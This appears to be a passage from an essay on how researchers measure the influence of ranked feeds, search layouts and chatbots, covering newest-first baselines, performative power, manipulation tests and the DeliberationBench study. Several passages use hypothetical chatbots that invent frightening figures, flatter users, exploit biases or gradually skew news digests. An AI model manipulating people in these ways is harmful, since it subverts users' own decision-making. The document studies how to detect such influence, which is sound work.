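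Published audits of recommendation feeds use different baselines. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compares how often each party's politicians appeared in X's default feed with how often they posted, so it uses a party's share of posts to estimate its share of an unranked feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter before it became X, uses both a newest-first feed and the frequencies expected from the accounts people follow. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots with fixed interests watched videos, and one baseline is how often matching videos appeared before amplification began. TikTok's recommender was running from the start, so this baseline excludes only the effect of what it had learned about the account.

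### Twitter's holdout group

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old newest-first timeline. By 2020 this holdout group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. Few control groups are as good, because its members had never had the ranked timeline and Twitter didn't have to persuade anyone to give it up, whereas METR had to persuade its developers to work without AI.

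Huszár and colleagues followed tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. In Canada, the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

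The difference between parties disappeared when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party can share an audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. Without ranking, no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200 people. If ranking shows both of one party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200. If it shows the other party's politicians to different people, that party now reaches 400. An auditor therefore has to choose whether to measure amplification by party or by politician, as well as what to compare it with.

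Ranking still affected what the holdout users saw, because their timelines included retweets by the accounts they followed, and most of those accounts belonged to people with ranked timelines. Twitter also continued to personalise their search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. The baseline is therefore a user with an unranked home timeline on a platform that ranks nearly everyone else's.

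Huszár and colleagues expect this leakage to make their figures too low. Suppose a tweet would reach 10% of users if Twitter had no ranking. With ranking, it reaches 30% of the users who have ranked timelines, and their retweets raise its reach in the holdout to 15%. The measured amplification is 30/15 − 1 = 100%, but compared with a Twitter without ranking it would be 30/10 − 1 = 200%. This reasoning is plausible, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't give an unbiased estimate of ranking's effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment affected the system it was testing.

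### Newest-first feeds in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta together ran a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that studied opinions, which Huszár and colleagues had not done. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting American users to newest-first feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The control group kept the ordinary ranking.

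*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the newest-first feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. The share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

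Some people with newest-first feeds used the time they saved on Meta's platforms to view other companies' ranked recommendations, which complicates the comparison. Iyer reports that people with these feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Their friends also still had ranked feeds and passed on what they found there.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had not changed. They suggested, in a statement quoted in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), that the experiment may have been too short or that the platforms may already have been around too long. If the second explanation is right, the experiment measured only the effect of stopping ranking and left out any effect ranking had already had.

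The main dispute is about the control group, which saw Facebook's ranked feed. After the vote, Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" changes to the ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. A considerable part of that difference may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

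A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. If the untrustworthy share in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. Had the changes cut the ranked share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1/0.76). The ordinary ranking would then still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than newest-first, about half the published gap. The changes came partway through the experiment, which makes the correction smaller, but a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so the 22% is only an illustration.

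Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which answers part of the objection. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the estimate is fair for the mixture of rankings Facebook used that autumn. It doesn't justify conclusions about Facebook's ranking in other months, though Bagchi and colleagues fear people have read it that way. The newest-first feed stayed the same during the study while Facebook's ranking changed, and outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

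### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiment only removed ranking. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a newest-first "Following" feed, so researchers could test both adding and removing ranking without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed.

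| Change in the share of people, in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

The first column compares people who moved from newest-first to ranking with similar people who stayed on newest-first. All three effects in that column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. About three times as many people took part in the test of switching ranking off, so a shortage of participants can't explain its lack of significant effects. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

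Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed people more conservative posts, and those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. People who later switch the ranking off still follow those activists and see their posts. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds. Among them, those who had spent the seven weeks with ranking had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their newest-first feeds than those who had stayed on newest-first. This evidence comes from a few hundred people at most, but it shows how earlier ranking can still affect a newest-first feed.

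The same process could explain why Facebook users' opinions didn't change in 2020. Another possible explanation is that the two columns describe different kinds of people. People on the newest-first feed before the experiment had chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality.

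The newest-first feed represents the absence of ranking in both columns, but the columns are useful for different decisions. A platform deciding whether to introduce ranking needs the first, while a regulator deciding whether to make X switch it off needs the second. On this evidence, the regulator should not expect opinions to move back within seven weeks.

Other experiments on X compare ranked feeds only with other ranked feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to intercept the ranked feed in batches of 35 posts and reorder the political ones. The experiment covered 1,256 American users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how people felt about the opposing party.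 A larger project assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Its organisers report in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the alternatives reduced polarisation.

Both experiments used the platform's existing ranking as the baseline. They are good evidence that a platform could make people less hostile by changing its ranking, and that feeds can affect political feelings over the course of a study. They don't show whether people are more hostile now than they would be if platforms had never ranked their feeds.

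### Bots that copy a viewer and then stop

YouTube has no newest-first version of its recommendations to compare with. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real people's viewing histories instead. They picked 125 histories from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. Ninety-three of the histories came from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right.

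For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would infer the same tastes for all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always picked the top suggestion beside the video, one picked a random suggestion from the same list, and one picked a random video from the homepage.

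The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When other bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one, the suggestions beside the videos became moderate within about 30 videos, though some far-right videos remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that any effect the recommender has is moderating. They limit this conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019.

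The method uses a person's recorded viewing history to represent what they would watch without the recommender. This is its weak point, because the person made that history on YouTube, with recommendations on the screen. Suppose a man's viewing scores 0.20 on a scale of partisanship, a bot that lets YouTube choose scores 0.12, and he would have scored 0.10 if YouTube had recommended nothing. The experiment would find that the recommender is 0.08 more moderate than he is. Yet the recommendations have doubled the partisanship of what he watches, because he picks the most partisan suggestions from each list. Years of earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped his tastes.

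The experiment is evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads passive viewers towards extremes, since the bots were completely passive. It can't show what active viewers would watch if YouTube offered them no suggestions.

### The case against newest-first, and for it

Newest-first order is itself an algorithm, one that ranks new posts above older ones regardless of quality. An account that posts 20 times a day has 20 chances to be near the top when a user opens the app.

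*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the model, an account's visibility grows with its number of posts raised to a power γ. Under Twitter's ranking, γ was below 1. If γ were 0.5, posting ten times as often would make an account about 3.2 times as visible, other things being equal. The paper assumes that in a newest-first feed, visibility is proportional to the number of posts, so the same account would be ten times as visible.

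Newest-first feeds favour organisations that publish around the clock. Gauthier and colleagues found that on X in 2023, news outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in newest-first feeds and 11.3% in ranked feeds. The same ratio could be described as the ranking demoting news or as newest-first order promoting it.

Ranking also influences newest-first feeds, because it changes whom people follow, as the experiment on X showed. Reposts can add to this influence. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, participants did not follow about 4,800 of the roughly 12,200 accounts that appeared in their newest-first feeds. Those accounts appeared because someone the participants did follow had retweeted them, and that person may well have found the tweet in a ranked feed.

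There are good objections to calling a newest-first feed neutral, but an auditor can still use it as a reference policy. Its rule fits in a sentence, and anyone who has the posts and the list of accounts a person follows can rebuild the feed years later, whereas nobody outside Meta can rebuild Facebook's ranking of November 2020. Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first one also separates some of the platform's choices from the user's. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets in the ranked and newest-first timelines of 806 users. The ranked timelines contained more emotional tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Because the newest-first timelines already reflected whom these people had chosen to follow, those choices alone could not explain the difference.

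Milli and colleagues still could not tell whether people wanted the angrier tweets. Someone who follows a columnist may enjoy her furious posts more than her calm ones but have no way to ask for only the furious ones. The researchers therefore asked people which of the tweets they wanted to see, and built a third timeline from the answers. People did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. The third timeline had less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user. A later paper, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026), similarly reports that X's ranking favours posts that clash with users' own values, perhaps because people stop to argue with them.

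If an auditor finds that ranking gives a party 40% more reach than a newest-first feed, another team can check the result. The figure becomes misleading when a newspaper reports it without mentioning the newest-first feed. Auditors also have to make sure that the feed really is newest-first. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* reports that by early 2025 X was ranking both of its feeds algorithmically, although the "Following" feed still gave priority to recent posts.

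Researchers can also simulate what would happen if everyone had a newest-first feed, which no trial on individual users can show. When Pisani and colleagues did this for Italian Twitter, simulated users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of opposing camps overlapped more, in every month studied. The results are rough, because the model reproduced engagement much better than it reproduced the separation between camps. The simulation also assumes that politicians and news outlets would have written the same posts without ranking, but they would probably have written different ones.

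### When AI writes the posts

That last assumption matters more as software writes some of the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. The newest-first feed draws on the same supply. If campaigns have learned to write angry posts because ranking promotes them, the anger appears in both feeds, and an audit comparing them will miss it.

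AI could make posts adapt faster to the way a feed orders them. A program can test many versions of a message and keep the ones that spread, which would fill ranked feeds with posts made to suit the ranking. It can also post all day at little cost, which keeps its posts near the top of a newest-first feed. So AI-written posts can flood both the ranked feed and the newest-first feed it is compared with, though at different speeds.

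Suppose AI accounts write 30% of the posts in a town's ranked feeds and 10% of the posts in its newest-first feeds. Measured by share of posts, ranking amplifies them by 30/10 − 1, or 200%. The next year they post ten times as often, while people post as much as before. Their share of the newest-first feeds rises to 100/190, or about 53%. If their share of the ranked feeds rises to 40%, amplification falls to 40/53 − 1, or about −25%. An auditor would conclude that ranking reduces the share of AI posts people see, although people with ranked feeds see more of them than a year earlier.

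Publishing the shares alongside the ratio would help. A platform could also build each feed twice, once with the AI accounts' posts and once without. Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in Dana's ranked feed make false claims about the school loan, compared with 10 in her newest-first feed. Without the AI accounts' posts, both figures are 4. Ranking then increases her exposure to the false claims by 20%, while ranking and the AI accounts together triple it.

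To filter AI accounts out of a feed, the platform would first have to identify them, which is hard because many people now draft their own posts with a chatbot. Even a perfect filter would leave in the posts that people wrote to answer the AI accounts or compete with them. It also couldn't add the posts that a neighbour would have written about the school loan if she hadn't given up because nobody could find her posts among the others.

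## Standards that do not need an AI-free world

Researchers have built standards for judging an AI's influence that don't require knowing what the town would be like without AI. No audit can recover the posts that Dana's neighbour never wrote, so these standards rely on comparisons that can be made. For example, a platform can find out what would happen if it changed its feed slightly, and an investigator can check whether a chatbot lied.

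### Small changes to the present system

Competition authorities also lost their baseline when online services became free. Economists usually measure a firm's power by how far it can raise its price above the price under perfect competition, but nobody knows what perfect competition would look like among search engines that charge nothing. The economist Jacques Crémer said, "We have lost the competitive benchmark." Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, start from the present instead and ask how much a firm could change people by changing what it does.

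Let z(u) be some fact about user u under the firm's current policy, such as how long she watches political videos, and let z_f(u) be the same fact if the firm switched to policy f. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all available policies f, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is the size of the difference. Suppose a feed has two users and could adopt either of two new rankings. Ranking A would raise one user's support for the school loan by 6 points and lower the other's by 4. Ranking B would raise both by 3. Average support would change more under B, but the feed's performative power is 5, from ranking A, because opposite shifts do not cancel.

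The answer depends on which policies, people and facts the investigator includes. Hardt and colleagues also stress that having power is not the same as causing harm, and recommend treating a high figure as a reason to look more closely.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tried the idea on web search. They had in mind the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping-comparison sites down its results while showing its own service in prominent boxes. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that could rearrange a results page before they saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid the advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined such changes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept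 45,625 of them, nearly all on Google.

The top result got 43% of the clicks in its usual place and 24% when it moved down one place, so it lost about 44% of its visitors. It lost more than half when it moved down two places. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, the box, the advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced its visitors by 66%.

The researchers use these figures to estimate how much traffic Google could redirect from another company's site. They imagine a site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is one of the top two results. They cautiously assume an average loss of 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%, of those visits. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

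Small changes are also practical to test. Volunteers in an early trial showed no sign of noticing the swaps, but an experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. The experiment also tested only a few of the changes Google could make. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the effect of any one change is a lower bound on performative power, because the firm may have a stronger option that nobody tested.

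Adding up effects from separate searches also assumes that one person's results don't affect what anyone else does. That assumption is reasonable for kettle shopping but not for a social feed. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that controls only whose posts people see, where people care about what others will do. Collective action rises when the platform shows people more posts from the users most inclined to act, and falls when it shows more from the least inclined. In principle, a platform could change how many people campaign for Dana's school without altering any posts. An experiment that rearranged one person's feed at a time would miss most of that power.

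Performative power also doesn't measure past influence. Suppose a feed has moved its users' average support for a policy from 50 to 70 over three years, and no ranking it could adopt now would move anyone by more than 3 points. Its performative power is at most 3, regardless of how much it has already moved users. Conversely, a new feed with impressionable users might have a performative power of 20 without having influenced anyone yet.

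Redundant systems cause a milder problem. Hardt and colleagues prove that in a simple market, two firms selling perfect substitutes can each have zero power. Similarly, none of the five assistants that gave Noor the same advice could change her vote alone. Hardt and colleagues also show that when firms divide a market evenly, their powers add up if they collude. A regulator could therefore treat the five assistants as one firm and ask how Noor would vote if they all changed their advice together. That would measure their joint power over her now, but still not their past effect on her opinions.

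### How the influence worked

A process test judges only how a system influenced someone, regardless of how much. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because causing a false belief is one way to hide an influence.

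El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapt the idea to chatbots. They define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to subvert or degrade that person's decision-making. The definition leaves out intent. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The paper also lists techniques a reviewer can look for in a transcript, including flattery, false claims of expertise, fearmongering and cherry-picking.

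This test gives sensible results in Dana's two hardest cases. The chatbot that invents a frightening tax figure fails, even though she was already going to vote no, and the one that corrects a false rumour passes despite changing her vote.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad. Advice to count calories, for example, can help one person but endanger another who is underweight. They add that outcomes have many other causes, which makes a system's contribution hard to isolate.

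Process tests for lies need almost no counterfactuals. An investigator can compare the chatbot's figure with the town's own calculation without knowing what Dana would otherwise have believed. Cherry-picking is harder to test for, because if a chatbot gives her three true arguments against the loan and none for it, someone has to decide what a fair selection would contain.

Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden only if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if she tried. The second condition involves a small counterfactual, about what she would find if she looked. Researchers could ask people to look, but Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that asking may lead people to report influence that wasn't there. They also point out that many AI systems may already count as covert, because people understand so little about how they work.

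Judging an AI's intent involves a counterfactual about the machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person. This comparison is much easier than most because an engineer can run the same chatbot twice under different conditions, which nobody can do with Dana's evening.

Judging whether an AI exploits a weakness such as a bias does need a baseline of its own, because a bias is a predictable departure from some standard of good judgement. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. A chatbot could similarly tell Dana that the town will gain a state grant if the loan passes, or that it will lose the grant if the loan fails. The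 second version may exploit her fear of loss, but the first may make her care too little, and every version has some framing.

A reasonable standard is what people decide after hearing both versions. This is also a counterfactual, but a researcher could test it in an afternoon by randomly assigning people to hear one version or both.

"Degrade" is harder to apply than "exploit". Suppose Lena no longer checks the figures in her assistant's drafts. If the assistant inserts a misleading figure that would work only on someone who doesn't check, it exploits a weakness she has now, whatever caused it. But to decide whether the assistant has degraded her judgement, we have to know either how carefully she would check if she had never used it or how carefully a person in her job ought to check. The second standard is easier to use because her employer and customers can argue about it openly without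 guessing how she would have behaved without the assistant.

Even a clear standard is hard to apply when a conversation mixes rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise while also shaming a client about his body.

A more serious problem is slow drift in which no single step is bad. Suppose Noor's AI news digest picks five local stories each day. Every story is accurate, the digest explains its choices, and she can change the settings. Because she usually opens stories about burglaries, it includes one every day. After two years she is convinced that burglary is rising, although it has fallen by a third. A reviewer could read any one of the 730 digests and find nothing wrong.

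El-Sayed and colleagues argue for examining the process partly because long conversations allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. But a reviewer who checks one output at a time will miss this gradual persuasion. Kanwal and Tran would instead judge the whole path of a person's preferences. In Noor's case, a reviewer could count the stories in two years of digests and find that 20% were about burglaries, compared with perhaps 4% in the local newspaper. That would reveal the drift, but it makes the newspaper a reference policy, and its editors choose stories too.

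Lena lost her skill at writing even though every letter her assistant drafted was honest help that she had asked for. Adding up assessments of the individual letters would not reveal that loss.

### Discussion among people as a benchmark

If every way of presenting the news or the school loan influences people, one could compare an AI system with a human process that most people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as this standard, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens on policy proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again.

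*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) says, in summary, that an AI's influence on a user should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic. This standard still relies on a counterfactual, since the user never attended such a poll. But other people did, and the organisers recorded how their opinions changed.

The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants and covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as taxes, fossil fuels, voting rules and the design of chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of these participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked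 to it about travel. To test the models' ordinary behaviour, the researchers told them only to keep their names secret, according to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*. They also told the models in the control group to stick to travel.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people's views moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they moved opinion, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

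One result did not match. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots flatter people more than political opponents do, but they have not confirmed it.

The association is reassuring, but it would miss some kinds of bias. Suppose three proposals all favour the same party, and the polls moved support for them by +0.5, 0 and −0.5. If a chatbot moved support by +1, +0.5 and 0, its effects would correlate perfectly with those of the polls, even though it moved support for every proposal half a point too far in that party's favour. A chatbot could also move people in the right direction with bad arguments, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning and do not claim that a perfect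 one is ideal.

Someone also has to write the briefing materials, which Hewitt and colleagues admit cannot be free of bias. A model might get a worse result because it did better than the poll, for instance by supplying a fact the briefing left out.

The benchmark also needs new polls because old ones go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues already had to leave out immigration. Three of the four polls took place between 2019 and 2022, when few participants could have asked a chatbot for help, but future participants will be able to.

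An invented example shows how this could hide a problem. Suppose discussion among people would raise support for a proposal by 1 point, while a conversation with today's chatbots lowers it by 1. The benchmark should raise an alarm. But if 60% of the people at the next poll prepare with those chatbots and adopt their view, while the other 40% respond to the discussion, the poll's average shift is

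0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

The poll and the chatbots now agree in direction, and the alarm stays silent.

AI use before the poll is less of a problem if the discussion can correct its effects. Suppose chatbots have already raised support from 5 to 6 with a misleading argument, and experts at the poll explain why it is misleading. Support then falls by 1 point in the poll, while new conversations with the chatbots still raise it slightly. The poll and the chatbots move support in opposite directions, which reveals the problem even though every participant arrived with AI-influenced views.

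Organisers can therefore include people whom AI has already influenced, as long as they keep the models they are testing from shaping the discussion itself, including the briefing materials. This is feasible for an event that lasts a few days, but banning only one company's chatbot would not be enough, because the six models moved people in such similar ways.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to use simulated users for routine tests and to recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. This would make the benchmark much cheaper, but a simulation with the same blind spots as the tested model could miss the cases that most need a human experiment.

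### Several baselines at once

When people cannot agree on a baseline, a researcher can calculate the effect against several and publish the whole range. A regulator could then choose to act only if the verdict is the same for every baseline.

Suppose a shopping assistant adds personal recommendations and a false countdown that tells customers an offer is about to end. A researcher measures how much customers spend each month on purchases they regret a week later. The amount is $60 with the countdown and $38 with the recommendations.

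| Baseline | Regretted spending | Effect of the countdown | Effect of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same assistant without either feature | $35 | +$25 | +$3 |
| A search engine | $40 | +$20 | −$2 |
| A human adviser | $30 | +$30 | +$8 |
| No help | $45 | +$15 | −$7 |

The countdown raises regretted spending by $15 to $30, depending on the baseline, so a regulator can act against it without deciding which baseline is best. The recommendations change regretted spending by between −$7 and +$8. They are better than no help but worse than a human adviser, so the regulator has to decide whether the assistant owes its customers as much care as a human adviser would.

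In the browser experiment, adding a shopping box reduced clicks on the top result by 23%, and adding both the box and advertisements reduced them by 44%. When the result also dropped one place, it lost 53% of its clicks with the box alone and 66% with both. These are different changes to the page, not different baselines for the same change, but anyone who accepts even one of the comparisons must accept that layout matters.

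*DeliberationBench* found that people's opinions were more spread out after the chatbot conversations than before, by about 0.1 points on each set of questions. That increase is significant compared with the participants' own earlier views, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). In the deliberative polls, the spread had shrunk by 0.13. So support for the claim that chatbots push opinions apart depends on the baseline, while the claim that they fail to bring opinions together as the polls did is better supported.

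A value of 0.07 is also weak evidence that the chatbots made no difference. With more participants, the result of that comparison might have matched the first. Researchers should therefore publish the uncertainty of each effect, so that readers can tell a real disagreement between baselines from too little data.

Requiring agreement gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list. If the company adds a high-pressure shopping channel where customers regret $70 a month, the countdown has an effect of −$10 compared with that channel, and the comparisons no longer agree. The regulator should fix the list before seeing any results and ask for a reason for each entry. A sensible reason is that a substantial number of customers would use that alternative, or that the company has a duty to match it.

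The rule also favours leaving things as they are, as does unambiguous desirability, which gives every version of a person a veto. That is appropriate for a ban, but for a minor precaution, such as a warning beside the recommendations, it would be reasonable to act on the human adviser comparison alone.

Agreement among baselines is weaker evidence if AI has affected all of them. If years of hurried online shopping have made people careless everywhere, regretted spending is higher in all four rows than it would otherwise be. The countdown would still be harmful, but even $30 might understate how much such tricks have cost people in total.

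### Which standard suits which job

A company can use the human benchmark before releasing a chatbot, while it can still change the model. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest including the results in model cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. They rightly do not want companies to train models to match the polls, since a model might learn to produce the same changes of opinion by worse means.

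Process tests suit enforcement because a regulator can tell companies in advance not to lie to customers or hide attempts to influence them, and can then search their records for violations. Article 5 of the AI Act already starts with the technique used, but it also requires a changed decision. For slow drift, the regulator would need records covering months of use and a published reference for what a fair selection looks like.

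Consent also needs a process test, because Lena's agreement to use the coach doesn't count if her employer lied to get it. Her employer may be able to change the coach's settings later, so she needs more than an honest account of what it does today. Before she signs, she should also know how far the coach could influence her under any of the settings available to her employer, which is what performative power measures.

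Measuring and reporting a system's effects against several baselines is usually better than using only one. A company deciding whether to keep a feature, a regulator comparing the assistant with human advisers, and a customer wondering whether to shop without help each need a different row of the table.
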